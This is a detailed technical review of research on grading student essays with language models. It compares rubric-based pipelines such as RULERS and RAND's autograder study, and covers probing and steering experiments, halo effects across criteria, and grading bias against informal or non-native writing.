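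| Model | Direct scoring | Separate criteria | AutoSCORE | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.391 | 0.447 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.480 | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.380 | 0.718 |

RULERS scores well above the other methods with all four models and passes 0.70 with three. AutoSCORE and CheckEval clearly beat direct scoring only with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. AutoSCORE did worse than direct scoring with GPT-4o, and both AutoSCORE and CheckEval did worse than direct scoring with Llama 3.1 70B. Elaborate designs are not always necessary elsewhere either. In a small pilot at the research organisation RAND, the best grader built on a single rubric did as well as human nonexperts.

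AutoSCORE looks better in the paper that introduced it. Each cell below shows the change in QWK from direct scoring to AutoSCORE.

| Model | Wang and colleagues, one question from the older ASAP | Hong and colleagues, ASAP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.443 → 0.391 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.197 → 0.355 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.480 → 0.459 |

Wang and colleagues wrote the extraction form for each task by hand. A form written for a specific question probably captures more than a general one for argumentative essays, and two of their three starting scores were low, which left more room for improvement. On short answers, QWK rose for all three models in English, but it fell for Llama 3.1 70B in science and for both Llama models in biology, where the rubric mostly counts key elements. They write that GPT-4o's exact agreement on essays rose by 26.9%, but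 in their table it fell from 28.0% to 26.9%.

Researchers find it hard to set up a rival's method as carefully as its inventors would. Hong and colleagues' summary of the separate-criteria method doesn't list quotes as a requirement, although the original method starts by finding them. If they left that step out, the method's figures in their table may be too low.

With GPT-4o-mini, RULERS also used more tokens per essay (about 4,800) than direct scoring (1,400) or AutoSCORE (3,700), but fewer than separate criteria (5,800).

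### How much of the gain comes from structure?

The main comparison is uneven, because RULERS had learned from 200 human-marked essays and its rivals from none. Hong and colleagues therefore put the rivals' marks through the same calibration. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, on the learner essays in DREsS, on SummHF, and on WebNLG, a collection of short texts that software wrote from structured data:

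| Collection | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | Best calibrated rival | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 (CheckEval) | 0.708 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.345 (direct scoring) | 0.529 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 (CheckEval) | 0.398 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 (CheckEval) | 0.614 |

On ASAP 2.0, calibration accounts for 0.083 of RULERS's lead over direct scoring. Hong and colleagues conclude that the remaining 0.166 depends on the structured signals from the checklist.

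Calibration used only the final marks from the competing methods, but for RULERS it also used the essay's length. When direct scoring gives two essays the same mark, calibrating that mark can't separate them, but adding length can. With 100 human-marked essays, RULERS reached 0.702, barely more than the 0.688 that Rangel and Davalos got from length alone.

The test essays were different, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that RULERS does about as well on ASAP 2.0 as a formula based only on length. The objections to word count as a criterion apply to RULERS too. A fair test of the checklist would give essay length to calibrated direct scoring too. Length may also explain why RULERS's results hardly differ between models, from 0.683 to 0.718, since an essay has the same length whichever model marks it. Hong and colleagues attribute this consistency largely to the locked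 rubric.

The lead on DREsS, 0.184 over the best calibrated rival, is harder to explain away because there is no comparable figure for length alone. The checklist also covers the same three criteria that the DREsS raters marked, so it starts closer to how they graded. Length could still account for some of the lead.

An earlier version of the paper removed one part of RULERS at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini:

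| Part removed | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.728 | 0.521 | 0.337 |
| Locked checklist | 0.699 | 0.481 | 0.314 |
| Evidence check | 0.690 | 0.470 | 0.328 |
| Calibration | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.281 |

Removing the locked checklist or the evidence check lowered QWK by 0.01 to 0.05. The later version of the paper gives standard errors for RULERS of about 0.006 on ASAP 2.0, 0.02 on DREsS and 0.03 on SummHF, so the drops on SummHF could be noise, while those on ASAP 2.0 are probably real. The reduced systems were still calibrated on human marks, which can make up for much of the loss from removing a part. In the later version, the prompt that wrote the checklist also had a slot for marked examples, so human marks could also enter the system there.

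Removing calibration lowered RULERS' score far more, to 0.264 on ASAP 2.0. Direct scoring got 0.458 in the later version, so a locked checklist with verified quotes produced raw marks further from the human ones than a plain rubric prompt did. Part of the reason may be the arithmetic that makes extreme marks so rare. If the earlier version also used length in its regression, removing calibration also removed length from the scoring.

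Calibration did not help every method. It lowered the QWK of the separate-criteria method on ASAP 2.0 from 0.557 to 0.496, so a school should test a calibrated grader on essays left out of the calibration.

All four models in these experiments date from 2024. It is unknown whether a locked checklist would help a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.1, which came close to human agreement in Rangel and Davalos's small test with only the rubric and a schema.

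### Rewording and reordering the rubric

If a locked checklist prevents drift, small changes to the rubric should not affect the marks. Hong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, DREsS and SummHF. In one version of each rubric, they listed the levels from lowest to highest instead of highest to lowest, and in another they paraphrased them.

RULERS did about as well with the reversed rubric as with the original, while direct scoring and AutoSCORE lost a lot of agreement, most visibly on ASAP 2.0. This is the paper's best evidence for locking the rubric, because the order of the levels has nothing to do with the quality of an essay, and a teacher who pastes in a rubric has no reason to think about it. However, RULERS's advantage may not come from locking alone. If the researchers refitted the calibration for each version of the rubric, that would have corrected for any general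 shift towards harsher or more generous marks.

The paraphrases are a weaker test because they may have changed the standard slightly. In the example Hong and colleagues print, the description of a 3 changes from "some confusing parts" to "minor ambiguities", which sounds like it describes better writing. Pol and Xie's experiment with affirming and negative rubrics had the same problem.

### Summaries, and rubrics that are vague to begin with

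RULERS did worst on SummHF, where people rated summaries from 1 to 7. With Llama 3.1 8B, its QWK was 0.206, compared with 0.259 for CheckEval without calibration. With Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 0.445 for RULERS and 0.461 for CheckEval, a gap smaller than the standard errors. With GPT-4o-mini and only 50 calibration texts, RULERS reached 0.281, while calibrated direct scoring reached 0.362.

One likely reason is that 50 examples are too few to fit 44 terms when the signals are weak. Another may be that summaries vary less in length than school essays, which would leave the regression without its most useful signal. Hong and colleagues point out that short quotes are poor evidence for qualities spread over a whole text, such as coherence.

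RULERS acknowledges a limit that more human marks would not remove. If a rubric is vague, inconsistent or out of step with how teachers mark, the checklist will have the same faults, and locking it applies them to every essay. Suppose a department's rubric says only that a good essay "shows critical thinking". The model has to decide what that means when it writes the checklist, and it might choose "mentions an opposing view". An essay that questioned its own evidence without mentioning an opposing view would then lose marks every time, even with quotes to support each decision. The department can at least read the checklist before using it and correct that item, which it can't do when the model interprets the phrase anew for each essay.

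Hong and colleagues warn that people could tailor their essays to a readable checklist, so they recommend regular audits and rotating the criteria. Each rotation would need a new locked file and probably a new set of human-marked essays for calibration, and marks from before and after the change would be based on different checklists.

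## RAND's comparison of grading pipelines: one rubric prompt against more elaborate designs

RULERS adds three stages to the rubric, which are a checklist, a check on quotes and a fit to human marks. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, published on 22 April 2026, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND tested whether extra stages improve a grader. Of the five methods they compared, the simplest, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, did best overall. It cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points against a baseline, but that figure doesn't measure the benefit of having a rubric.

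### One collection of essays and three of other texts

| Collection | What the models marked | Human reference marks |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 | One overall mark from 1 to 6, combined from two or three expert raters |
| BioTAQ | 48 biology answers by Mistral-7B, a small language model | Average of three biologists with doctorates, who had a list of 1 to 22 points for each question |
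| TwistDNA | 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA | A mark from 0 to 6 by one of three biologists |
| HarmBench | 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests | Three people's yes-or-no verdicts, added up to give 0 to 3 |

All four involve open-ended text and a written rubric, but only PERSUADE consists of student essays. Its holistic rubric has the same six mastery levels as ASAP 2.0's. BioTAQ resembles a short-answer test with a points-based mark scheme. The other two differ greatly from essay marking because a reply to a harmful request either helps or doesn't, and an agent's log can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

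The graders were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), all from 2024 or early 2025. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because they cost more and their marks are harder to reproduce.

### Five ways to use a rubric

The single-rubric method sends the instructions, the full rubric, the question and the answer in one request.

In criteria decomposition, OpenAI's o4-mini splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, each with its own description of every mark. A search program then looks for the weights that minimize error on a set of practice essays. Dev and colleagues used this method on PERSUADE and HarmBench, whose rubrics call for interpretation.

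The list-of-items method suits rubrics that already consist of separate points. The model answers 0 or 1 for each point in a separate request, and the program adds up the answers. The researchers ran it on BioTAQ and TwistDNA.

Metaprompting means asking a model to write the prompt. For the essays, o4-mini turned the rubric into a long prompt with an invented expert, "Dr. Elena Vargas", five dimensions, rules for combining them, and worked examples.

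The last method uses DSPy, a software framework that tunes prompts automatically. It tries different instructions and example answers, measures each version's error on graded practice texts, and keeps the version with the smallest error.

Decomposition and DSPy both need marked texts for training, and expert marks are scarce. Dev and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write texts, each meant to deserve a particular mark. They kept a text only if o4-mini independently gave it that mark and it was not too similar to an existing one. An expert then looked over the labels.

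### Normalised mean absolute error

The study measures error instead of agreement. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the model's mark and the human one, whichever is higher. Normalising it puts scales of different lengths on the same footing, usually by dividing by the width of the scale:

normalised MAE = average gap / (highest mark − lowest mark)

If human raters gave four essays 4, 3, 5 and 2, and a model gave them 3, 3, 4 and 4, the gaps would be 1, 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1. Dividing that average by 5, the width of a scale from 1 to 6, gives a normalised MAE of 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

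Unlike QWK, this measure does not correct for chance agreement, and it penalises score compression only lightly. In Rangel and Davalos's sample of 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays, a program that gave every essay a 3 would have a normalised MAE of 0.158. The mix of marks in the PERSUADE sample may differ, but an error of about 0.16 on school essays is not impressive.

### The baseline had the same rubric

Dev and colleagues gave the baseline graders the single-rubric prompt too, with small changes in wording for some models, so every baseline had a rubric. The baselines differed from the other graders in the model used. On HarmBench, the baseline was Prometheus 1, a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers made by training a Llama 2 model for grading. On TwistDNA, it was GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family.

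The 25-point gap is between GPT-4.1 and Prometheus on HarmBench, and the 9-point gap is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. Neither figure measures what a rubric adds, and neither comes from grading essays. Dev and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's advantage over Prometheus mainly to Prometheus's older, weaker base model.

On the essays, the baseline was Prometheus 2, a model with seven billion parameters. Its normalised MAE was 0.286, an average error of 1.4 marks on a six-mark scale. With the same rubric, the five newer models had errors between 0.119 and 0.136, 15 to 17 percentage points lower. Prometheus was a weak baseline, since giving every essay a 3 would probably have beaten it too.

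### What the elaborate methods did to essay marks

The more useful comparison is between methods with the model held constant. These are the normalised MAEs on PERSUADE, where lower is better:

| Model | Single rubric | Decomposed criteria | Model-written prompt | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
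| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

Decomposition did worse than the single prompt with every model. The gap was a hundredth of a mark for GPT-4.1 and about a fifth of a mark for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On HarmBench the gap was much larger, between 9 and 25 points.

The single prompt also did well against human graders, though they were not teachers. Three administrative assistants without special training in writing each marked 47 of the essays after a short practice session. Their normalised MAE was 0.159, and GPT-4.1's was about 0.03 lower in the researchers' most cautious analysis, or 0.15 of a mark. On the biology answers, research assistants and GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly. Dev and colleagues call this comparison a small, preliminary pilot. The savings are more certain, since GPT-4.1 marked 47 essays in ten seconds for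 about $0.19, while an assistant took five hours.

### Why splitting a rubric can hurt

Dev and colleagues suggest that decomposition overfitted, meaning the weights suited the synthetic essays but not real ones. Their figures support this. GPT-4.1 mini's error was between 0.083 and 0.099 on the synthetic essays when the rubric had two criteria with two or three parts each, and 0.142 on real essays with a decomposition of about that size.

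The published decomposition also has a fault that better weights would not fix. Under the instructions for the human pilot, students need not refer to any source text, and the rubric mentions only "examples, reasons, and other evidence". Yet the o4-mini version gives a 1 for evidence to an essay with little or none "from source texts", so a student who argued well from experience could lose marks despite following the instructions. The researchers checked the criteria by hand and changed nothing.

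A common objection to splitting, that errors add up across criteria, holds only if the errors tend to go in the same direction. If a model's errors on four criteria are independent and typically one mark in size, the average of the four is typically only half a mark out, but if the model is a mark too harsh on all four, the average is a mark too low.

Research on other collections has found both patterns. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers student responses in economics and medical education, the overall mark for both humans and models is the sum of the criterion marks, and summing smoothed out differences in how well the models marked each criterion. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that three models all marked ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, more harshly than human raters did, an error that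 averaging would not remove. Human raters put 36.3% of the criterion marks at 4 or 5, after rounding half marks up, while GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each put at most 4.2% there.

Another possible cause is that a model judging one part doesn't take the whole into account. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the three models with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once. They reached the same main conclusions both ways, although separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models. But they compared marks for each criterion, not an overall mark.

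Which text the grader splits into parts may matter more. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had models decide whether short factual answers were fully supported by a reference answer. Splitting the student-style answer into claims and checking each one worked badly when the answer left something out, because a list of its claims doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of half-complete answers this way, but 87% when it split the reference instead and looked for each part in the answer. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting references in half, which suits the second method, so the size of the gain would not carry over to essays. The result may still help explain why RULERS, which takes its checklist from the rubric, avoids this weakness of graders that start from the essay's own claims.

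Adding up points may also fail to reproduce an overall judgement. The PERSUADE rubric describes a 3, a 2 and a 1 by "one or more" weaknesses, so a single severe fault can decide the mark. RAND's decomposition instead takes a weighted average, with weights of 0.49 for structure, 0.28 for critical thinking, 0.15 for evidence and 0.08 for language. An essay with a 4 on everything except a 1 for language would get about 3.8, which rounds to 4. Read literally, the rubric would give it a 1 for errors that "persistently interfere with meaning".

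The cowboy essay shows the opposite problem. RULERS gave it marks of 4, 4, 3 and 3, which the same weights combine into 3.43. That rounds to 3, but the human rater gave the essay a 4. The rater seems to have let the strong argument make up for the weaker organisation and spelling, which neither the weights nor a literal reading of "one or more" would allow.

RAND's experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because Dev and colleagues did not compare independent errors with shared ones, or a weighted average with another way of combining the same criterion marks. Their result is strong evidence against this way of splitting a rubric, but weaker evidence against splitting in general.

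### Lists of points

The list-of-items method had the best chance of working on BioTAQ, because the biologists' mark is a count of points. For the three smaller models, error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 (Claude 3.5 Haiku), from 0.175 to 0.148 (GPT-4o mini) and from 0.152 to 0.136 (GPT-4.1 mini). It rose slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With 48 answers, only the change for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large compared with the uncertainty.

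Dev and colleagues think small models struggle to apply many criteria at once, while larger ones can. They also found that the method's error fell as the lists got longer, though each length from 17 to 22 points occurs in only one question. On TwistDNA the method raised the error of all five models. For a school, the case for lists is strongest when a small model marks answers against a long list of facts, which is very different from marking essays for quality of argument.

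### Prompts that models write or tune

The prompt that o4-mini wrote for the essays looks more exact than the original rubric, but an essay can fit none of its scoring rules, or two of them. A score of 4 requires at least 4 on argument, evidence and organisation and at least 3 on language and grammar. A score of 3 requires at least 3 on argument, evidence and organisation and a 2 on language or grammar. The cowboy essay has a 3 for organisation and nothing below 3, so it fits neither of these rules, nor any other in the prompt. An essay with 2s on argument, evidence and organisation and 1s on language and grammar fits the rules for both a 2 and a 1.

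These gaps did little harm on PERSUADE, where the model-written prompt performed about as well as the original for four of the five models. On HarmBench, metaprompting raised error sharply, to between 0.436 and 0.524, which was worse than Prometheus. Four of the models had almost the same error, which would happen if the new prompt pushed them towards the same answer whatever the text.

DSPy did worse than the single prompt in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. Dev and colleagues blame overfitting to the synthetic texts, but a more obvious problem is that the essay prompt they print asks for a mark from 1 to 4 on a scale that runs to 6, so a model following it could never give a 5 or a 6. The prompt lists five qualities to look for but doesn't describe the levels, and its four example essays all have a 3 or a 4. One of the essays with a 4, the top mark on this shortened scale,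 has errors in its greeting, "Dear, Principle".

This makes the DSPy prompt the closest thing in RAND's essay comparison to grading without a rubric. But its scale was also wrong, so nobody can tell how much of the error comes from the missing descriptions.

Tuning against real human marks has worked better. Harada and colleagues refined rubrics this way on the older ASAP essays, and the refined rubrics contained explicit rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". The rules o4-mini wrote for RAND were similar, but Harada's program kept a new rule only when it improved agreement with human marks on other essays.

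Even then, a change that helps some essays can hurt others. For example, raising the requirements for a 4 corrects the marks of essays that deserved a 3, but also lowers some essays that deserved their 4. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that counts corrections and new errors separately at each boundary between marks. In an illustrative example from the paper, the same rubric edit corrected 41 marks and spoiled 10 when it followed one earlier edit, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when it followed a different one. The optimiser learns from past edits to predict these effects, then accepts an edit only if it passes a test on essays that weren't used to write it.

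On ASAP 2.0, this raised GPT-5 mini's QWK from 0.136 with the original rubric to 0.451. The best of three existing optimisers reached 0.206. But the starting point is suspiciously low. GPT-5 mini matched the human mark on only 18% of essays, about half the rate of a program that always answers 3. Even 0.451 is below the 0.481 that the median open-weight model in Rangel and Davalos's test reached with an untuned rubric prompt. The optimiser may mostly have been repairing a poor prompt.

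### Three specialists and a chairman

Idowu and Almasoud, whose study of GPT-5.1 appeared in January 2026, also compared one grader with a more elaborate design, using 450 ASAP 2.0 essays. Their system has three specialists, which separately judge content, structure and language, each with instructions to ignore the others' concerns. A fourth request, the "chairman", combines their marks into a final mark. This must be 1 if any specialist gives a 1, and can be at most 3 if any gives a 2.

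RAND's weights combine the criteria in a way that lets strengths make up for a serious weakness, which the chairman's rules and the rubric's "one or more" wording both forbid.

| Grader | QWK | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, rubric only | 0.566 | 49.1% |
| Specialists, rubric only | 0.592 | 47.6% |
| One prompt, rubric and 12 example essays | 0.717 | 54.0% |
| Specialists, rubric and 12 example essays | 0.745 | 57.1% |

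Splitting the grading among specialists raised QWK by less than 0.03, with or without example essays, and lowered exact agreement when there were no examples. It also takes four requests per essay instead of one. Idowu and Almasoud report no margins of error, so a gain this small could be chance. Adding example essays raised QWK by about 0.15 in either design.

The overall gain was small, but the gain on the lowest-marked essays was larger. With the example essays in the prompt, the specialists matched the human mark on 22 of the 30 essays marked 1, compared with 14 for the single grader, and on 79 of the 120 marked 2, compared with 66. They did slightly worse on essays marked 3 and 4 and no better on those marked 5.

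Idowu and Almasoud credit the chairman's rules for the more accurate marks for the weakest essays, and they recommend the design for spotting students who need help. They didn't test the specialists without those rules, so their explanation is plausible but untested. They also don't report how many better essays the system wrongly marked 1. A school would need that figure to use the system for screening, because a rule that lets one specialist force a 1 could also flag many adequate essays.

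In both studies, splitting the task brought little or no benefit for its cost when the model already had the full rubric. RAND's decomposition raised error, while the specialists slightly improved QWK. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, measures and ways of combining the parts.

Neither study had a condition with the scale alone, so neither measures what the rubric contributes. RAND recommends a single plain rubric prompt by default, but it never tested that prompt with a set of human-marked essays covering every level, the one addition that clearly helped GPT-5.1. A plain prompt with good examples might therefore do better.

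## Probing 25 models: whether separate criteria are judged separately

RULERS gave the cowboy essay separate marks for position, evidence, organisation and language. A teacher who passes those marks on to the student assumes that spelling affected the language mark but not the evidence mark. Every analytic rubric depends on this assumption, and so do pipelines that mark one criterion at a time. Good agreement on the overall mark can't confirm it, because a model could give four similar marks based on a general impression of the essay.

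Human raters also let their overall impression affect their marks for separate criteria, which is called the halo effect. For example, a rater annoyed by spelling mistakes may also judge the evidence to be weak. Some similarity between the marks is legitimate, since students who write grammatical sentences often organise their essays well. Only the similarity that remains after allowing for the essays' real quality counts as halo.

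Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate judgements in the models' internal calculations. They used 75 answers from BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had given each answer one overall mark. The official rubric has six criteria, and each of the three writing tasks uses four of them.

| Task | Answers | Average length | Criteria besides grammar and vocabulary | Mean peak R² | Models that beat shuffled marks |
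|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers to questions | 21 | 47 words | Spelling and punctuation, task relevance | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 24 | 117 words | Cohesion, task relevance | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 30 | 214 words | Cohesion, argument relevance | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

The 25 open-weight models have between 0.13 and 10.3 billion parameters. All are base models, trained to continue text, with no further training to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues chose base models because instruction training could itself affect how a model represents a rubric. They chose small ones because a test centre that has to keep students' answers private could run such models itself.

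### Predicting the human mark from a model's activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple formula, fitted afterwards, that predicts something from these activations. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the grading prompt, where the model would write its mark, and fitted a ridge regression to predict the human mark. They tested it by leaving out one answer at a time, fitting the probe on the rest and predicting the missing answer's mark.

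R² measures how well the predictions match the human marks. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average mark, and negative for worse ones. The table gives the R² of each model's best layer, averaged over the 25 models. Each model has 16 to 42 layers, so the best layer could score well by chance. Huang and colleagues therefore shuffled the human marks 1,000 times, refitted the probes and corrected for the number of layers. Every model still beat chance on the essays, but only nine did on the short answers, where there was less text and less data.

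A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The signal usually faded to about two thirds of its peak by the last layer, and the models' own marks had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human marks. The probe could also rely on something that merely accompanies good writing, such as length, which predicted human marks on ASAP 2.0 better than any open-weight model that Rangel and Davalos tested.

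### A direction for each criterion

To find out how the models represent single criteria, Huang and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 26 highly marked answers to be worse on one criterion at a time, keeping the meaning and length about the same. For example, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" when the grammar was made worse, and "Three tuors will be given" when the spelling was. Two trained BESTEP graders, working separately, identified the intended criterion in all 104 degraded answers.

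The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the degraded versions from the average for the originals. The difference is a direction, a pattern of changes in the activations that goes with, for example, better grammar. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

If a model represents grammar separately, its grammar direction for essays should be more similar to its grammar direction for the other tasks than to its vocabulary direction for essays. This was true in 99% of the reliably measured cases for the essay task and 90% for the emails, but only 6% for the short answers. After correction for noise, the similarity between argument relevance and grammar was −0.10, so the models represent these two quite separately. The similarity was higher between grammar and vocabulary (0.49) and between cohesion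 and vocabulary (0.61).

Grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00, but this may be partly due to the rewriting. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, the version with worse spelling also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a model might treat as a grammatical error. The graders could recognise the intended change, but their check doesn't show that everything else stayed the same.

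### Steering the mark

Steering tests whether a direction affects the mark. While the model processes the grading prompt, the researchers add the direction to the activations at one layer, at a strength of 5% to 50% of the activations' typical size. They compare the model's expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by their probabilities, with and without the addition. For example, a model that gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5 has an expected mark of 4.1. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected mark rises to 4.3.

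Huang and colleagues steered each degraded answer along the direction for its own criterion and along the directions for the others. They reasoned that if the model judged the criteria independently, steering along the grammar direction should help an answer with bad grammar more than steering along the vocabulary direction.

Steering raised the mark for five of the six criteria, by 0.17 to 0.36 marks on average. But the matching direction raised it by only 0.0074 marks more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the effect. Among the four criteria that both moved the mark and had reliable directions, none of the ten possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction. Results were similar for the seven models whose marks agreed best with the human ones. When the researchers removed the component shared by all the criteria in a task, the directions no longer raised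 the mark, so most of the effect came from that component.

Argument relevance was the exception, with one of the most distinct directions but no detectable effect on the mark. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. Huang and colleagues think the models' marks may depend more on surface features than on the quality that the probes detect, though they say the experiment only suggests this.

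Noise in the directions may hide some separation between criteria, since each direction comes from only five to 12 pairs of answers. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction raised the mark by 0.670 and a mismatched one by 0.605. The 0.065 difference is still small, but it exceeds the 0.05 marks that Huang and colleagues had chosen as a meaningful margin.

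A larger problem is that the experiment measured one overall mark, not a mark for each criterion. Suppose a grader judges four criteria separately and averages them. Raising its grammar judgement by one mark raises the overall mark by a quarter, whether the essay's weakness is grammar or vocabulary, so steering would look unselective even for this grader. Steering the criterion that matches the essay's weakness would have a clear advantage only if strong criteria had no room to rise or if the weakest criterion limited the overall mark. The result therefore shows that the models lack the independent controls that Huang and colleagues were looking for, but it is weaker evidence that the models don't judge the criteria separately. A more direct experiment would ask a model for separate grammar and vocabulary marks and check whether steering grammar moves only the grammar mark.

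The findings also may not carry over to the graders schools use, which are usually larger and trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with their use of a single test, a small number of answers and a single grading prompt.

### Do models show more halo than human raters?

Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the shared control. The models may merge criteria that are separate in the test, or they may reproduce a pattern in human marking, where marks for different criteria tend to rise and fall together. The 75 answers have only overall human marks, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

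*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in the marks themselves. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Portuguese essays written for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official criteria. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each essay, the severity of each grader and the difficulty of each criterion. Halo is the average correlation between the remaining errors on different criteria, so 0 means no halo.

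The models averaged 0.26, against 0.15 for trained human raters on two questions from the older ASAP collection. The two groups had marked different essays in different languages, so the higher average was not clear evidence of more halo in the models. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models mark the ASAP essays on the human raters' criteria and analysed the models' and humans' marks together.

| ASAP question | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
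|---|---|---|---|
| Question 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Question 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now most of the models showed less halo than either human rater. The human raters' halo figures had also risen sharply, although their marks had not changed, because the statistic depends on which graders are in the analysis. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, and schools have reason to distrust any comparison of halo figures between studies.

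### Asking about one criterion at a time

Sending a separate request for each criterion is a simple way to reduce halo, because the model can't copy the pattern of marks it has already written. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models on the Portuguese essays, and halo fell for five of them. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with human marks. The human marks on the Portuguese essays had a halo of 0.48, more than the models had even when they marked all the criteria together. A grader that separated the criteria perfectly might therefore agree less with these human marks, because it wouldn't reproduce their halo.

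*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) tested how asking about criteria together or separately affects agreement. It used 141 literature reviews by graduate students in Canada who speak English as a second language. Two or three experts had marked nearly all of the reviews on nine criteria, each on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B marked the reviews in three ways: all nine criteria in one reply, one criterion at a time in the same conversation, and each criterion in a separate conversation.

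Models tended to agree most with the experts when they judged each criterion in a separate conversation, especially compared with judging all the criteria in a single reply. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the human raters also judged each criterion independently, though models may simply do better on shorter tasks. The effect was small, and each model gave fairly similar marks in all three conditions.

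The criterion mattered more. The models' marks were closest to the experts' on the choice of sources, the use of sources and citations, grammar, and academic vocabulary. They were further off on structure and clarity of ideas, and furthest on cohesion, which this rubric defines as the use of connectors. On cohesion, the models' marks were consistently more than one point away from the experts', so they missed even adjacent agreement.

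These results look like the reverse of those from Kucia and colleagues, whose best model agreed most closely with human raters on cohesion and marked grammar too harshly. The studies used different models, writers and measures, and cohesion may not mean the same thing in both rubrics. Wang and colleagues' rubric has separate criteria for the flow of ideas and for the connectors that signal it, so a model has to mark the use of "however" and "therefore" separately from the logic they express. A school can't assume that a model will be reliable on a criterion because it was reliable on one with the same name elsewhere.

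Low agreement on a criterion can also have different causes. On the content criterion in DREsS, Kucia and colleagues found an average bias of only +0.18 but a QWK of 0.391, so the model and the human raters disagreed mostly about which essays had better content.

A prompt can state how two criteria differ. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to assess only one aspect of a learner's essay. The prompt describes intelligibility as whether a reader can decode the language, and adds that an intelligible essay may still make no logical sense. But an experiment on writing style suggests that a model may not keep to such a limit.

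### Lower marks for style, despite instructions to ignore it

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard academic English, then made three versions of each that were meant to have the same content. One had grammar and spelling errors, one used informal language, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version from 1 to 10 for content.

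The prompt did cover style. It included the instruction "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", and a second one against penalising informal or non-standard English. The marks fell anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

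All six drops are statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language also varied little from essay to essay. Jadhav and colleagues report an effect size of 4.25, meaning the average penalty was 4.25 times the standard deviation of the penalties. With whole-number marks, at least 16 of the 20 essays must have lost exactly two marks to produce that figure.

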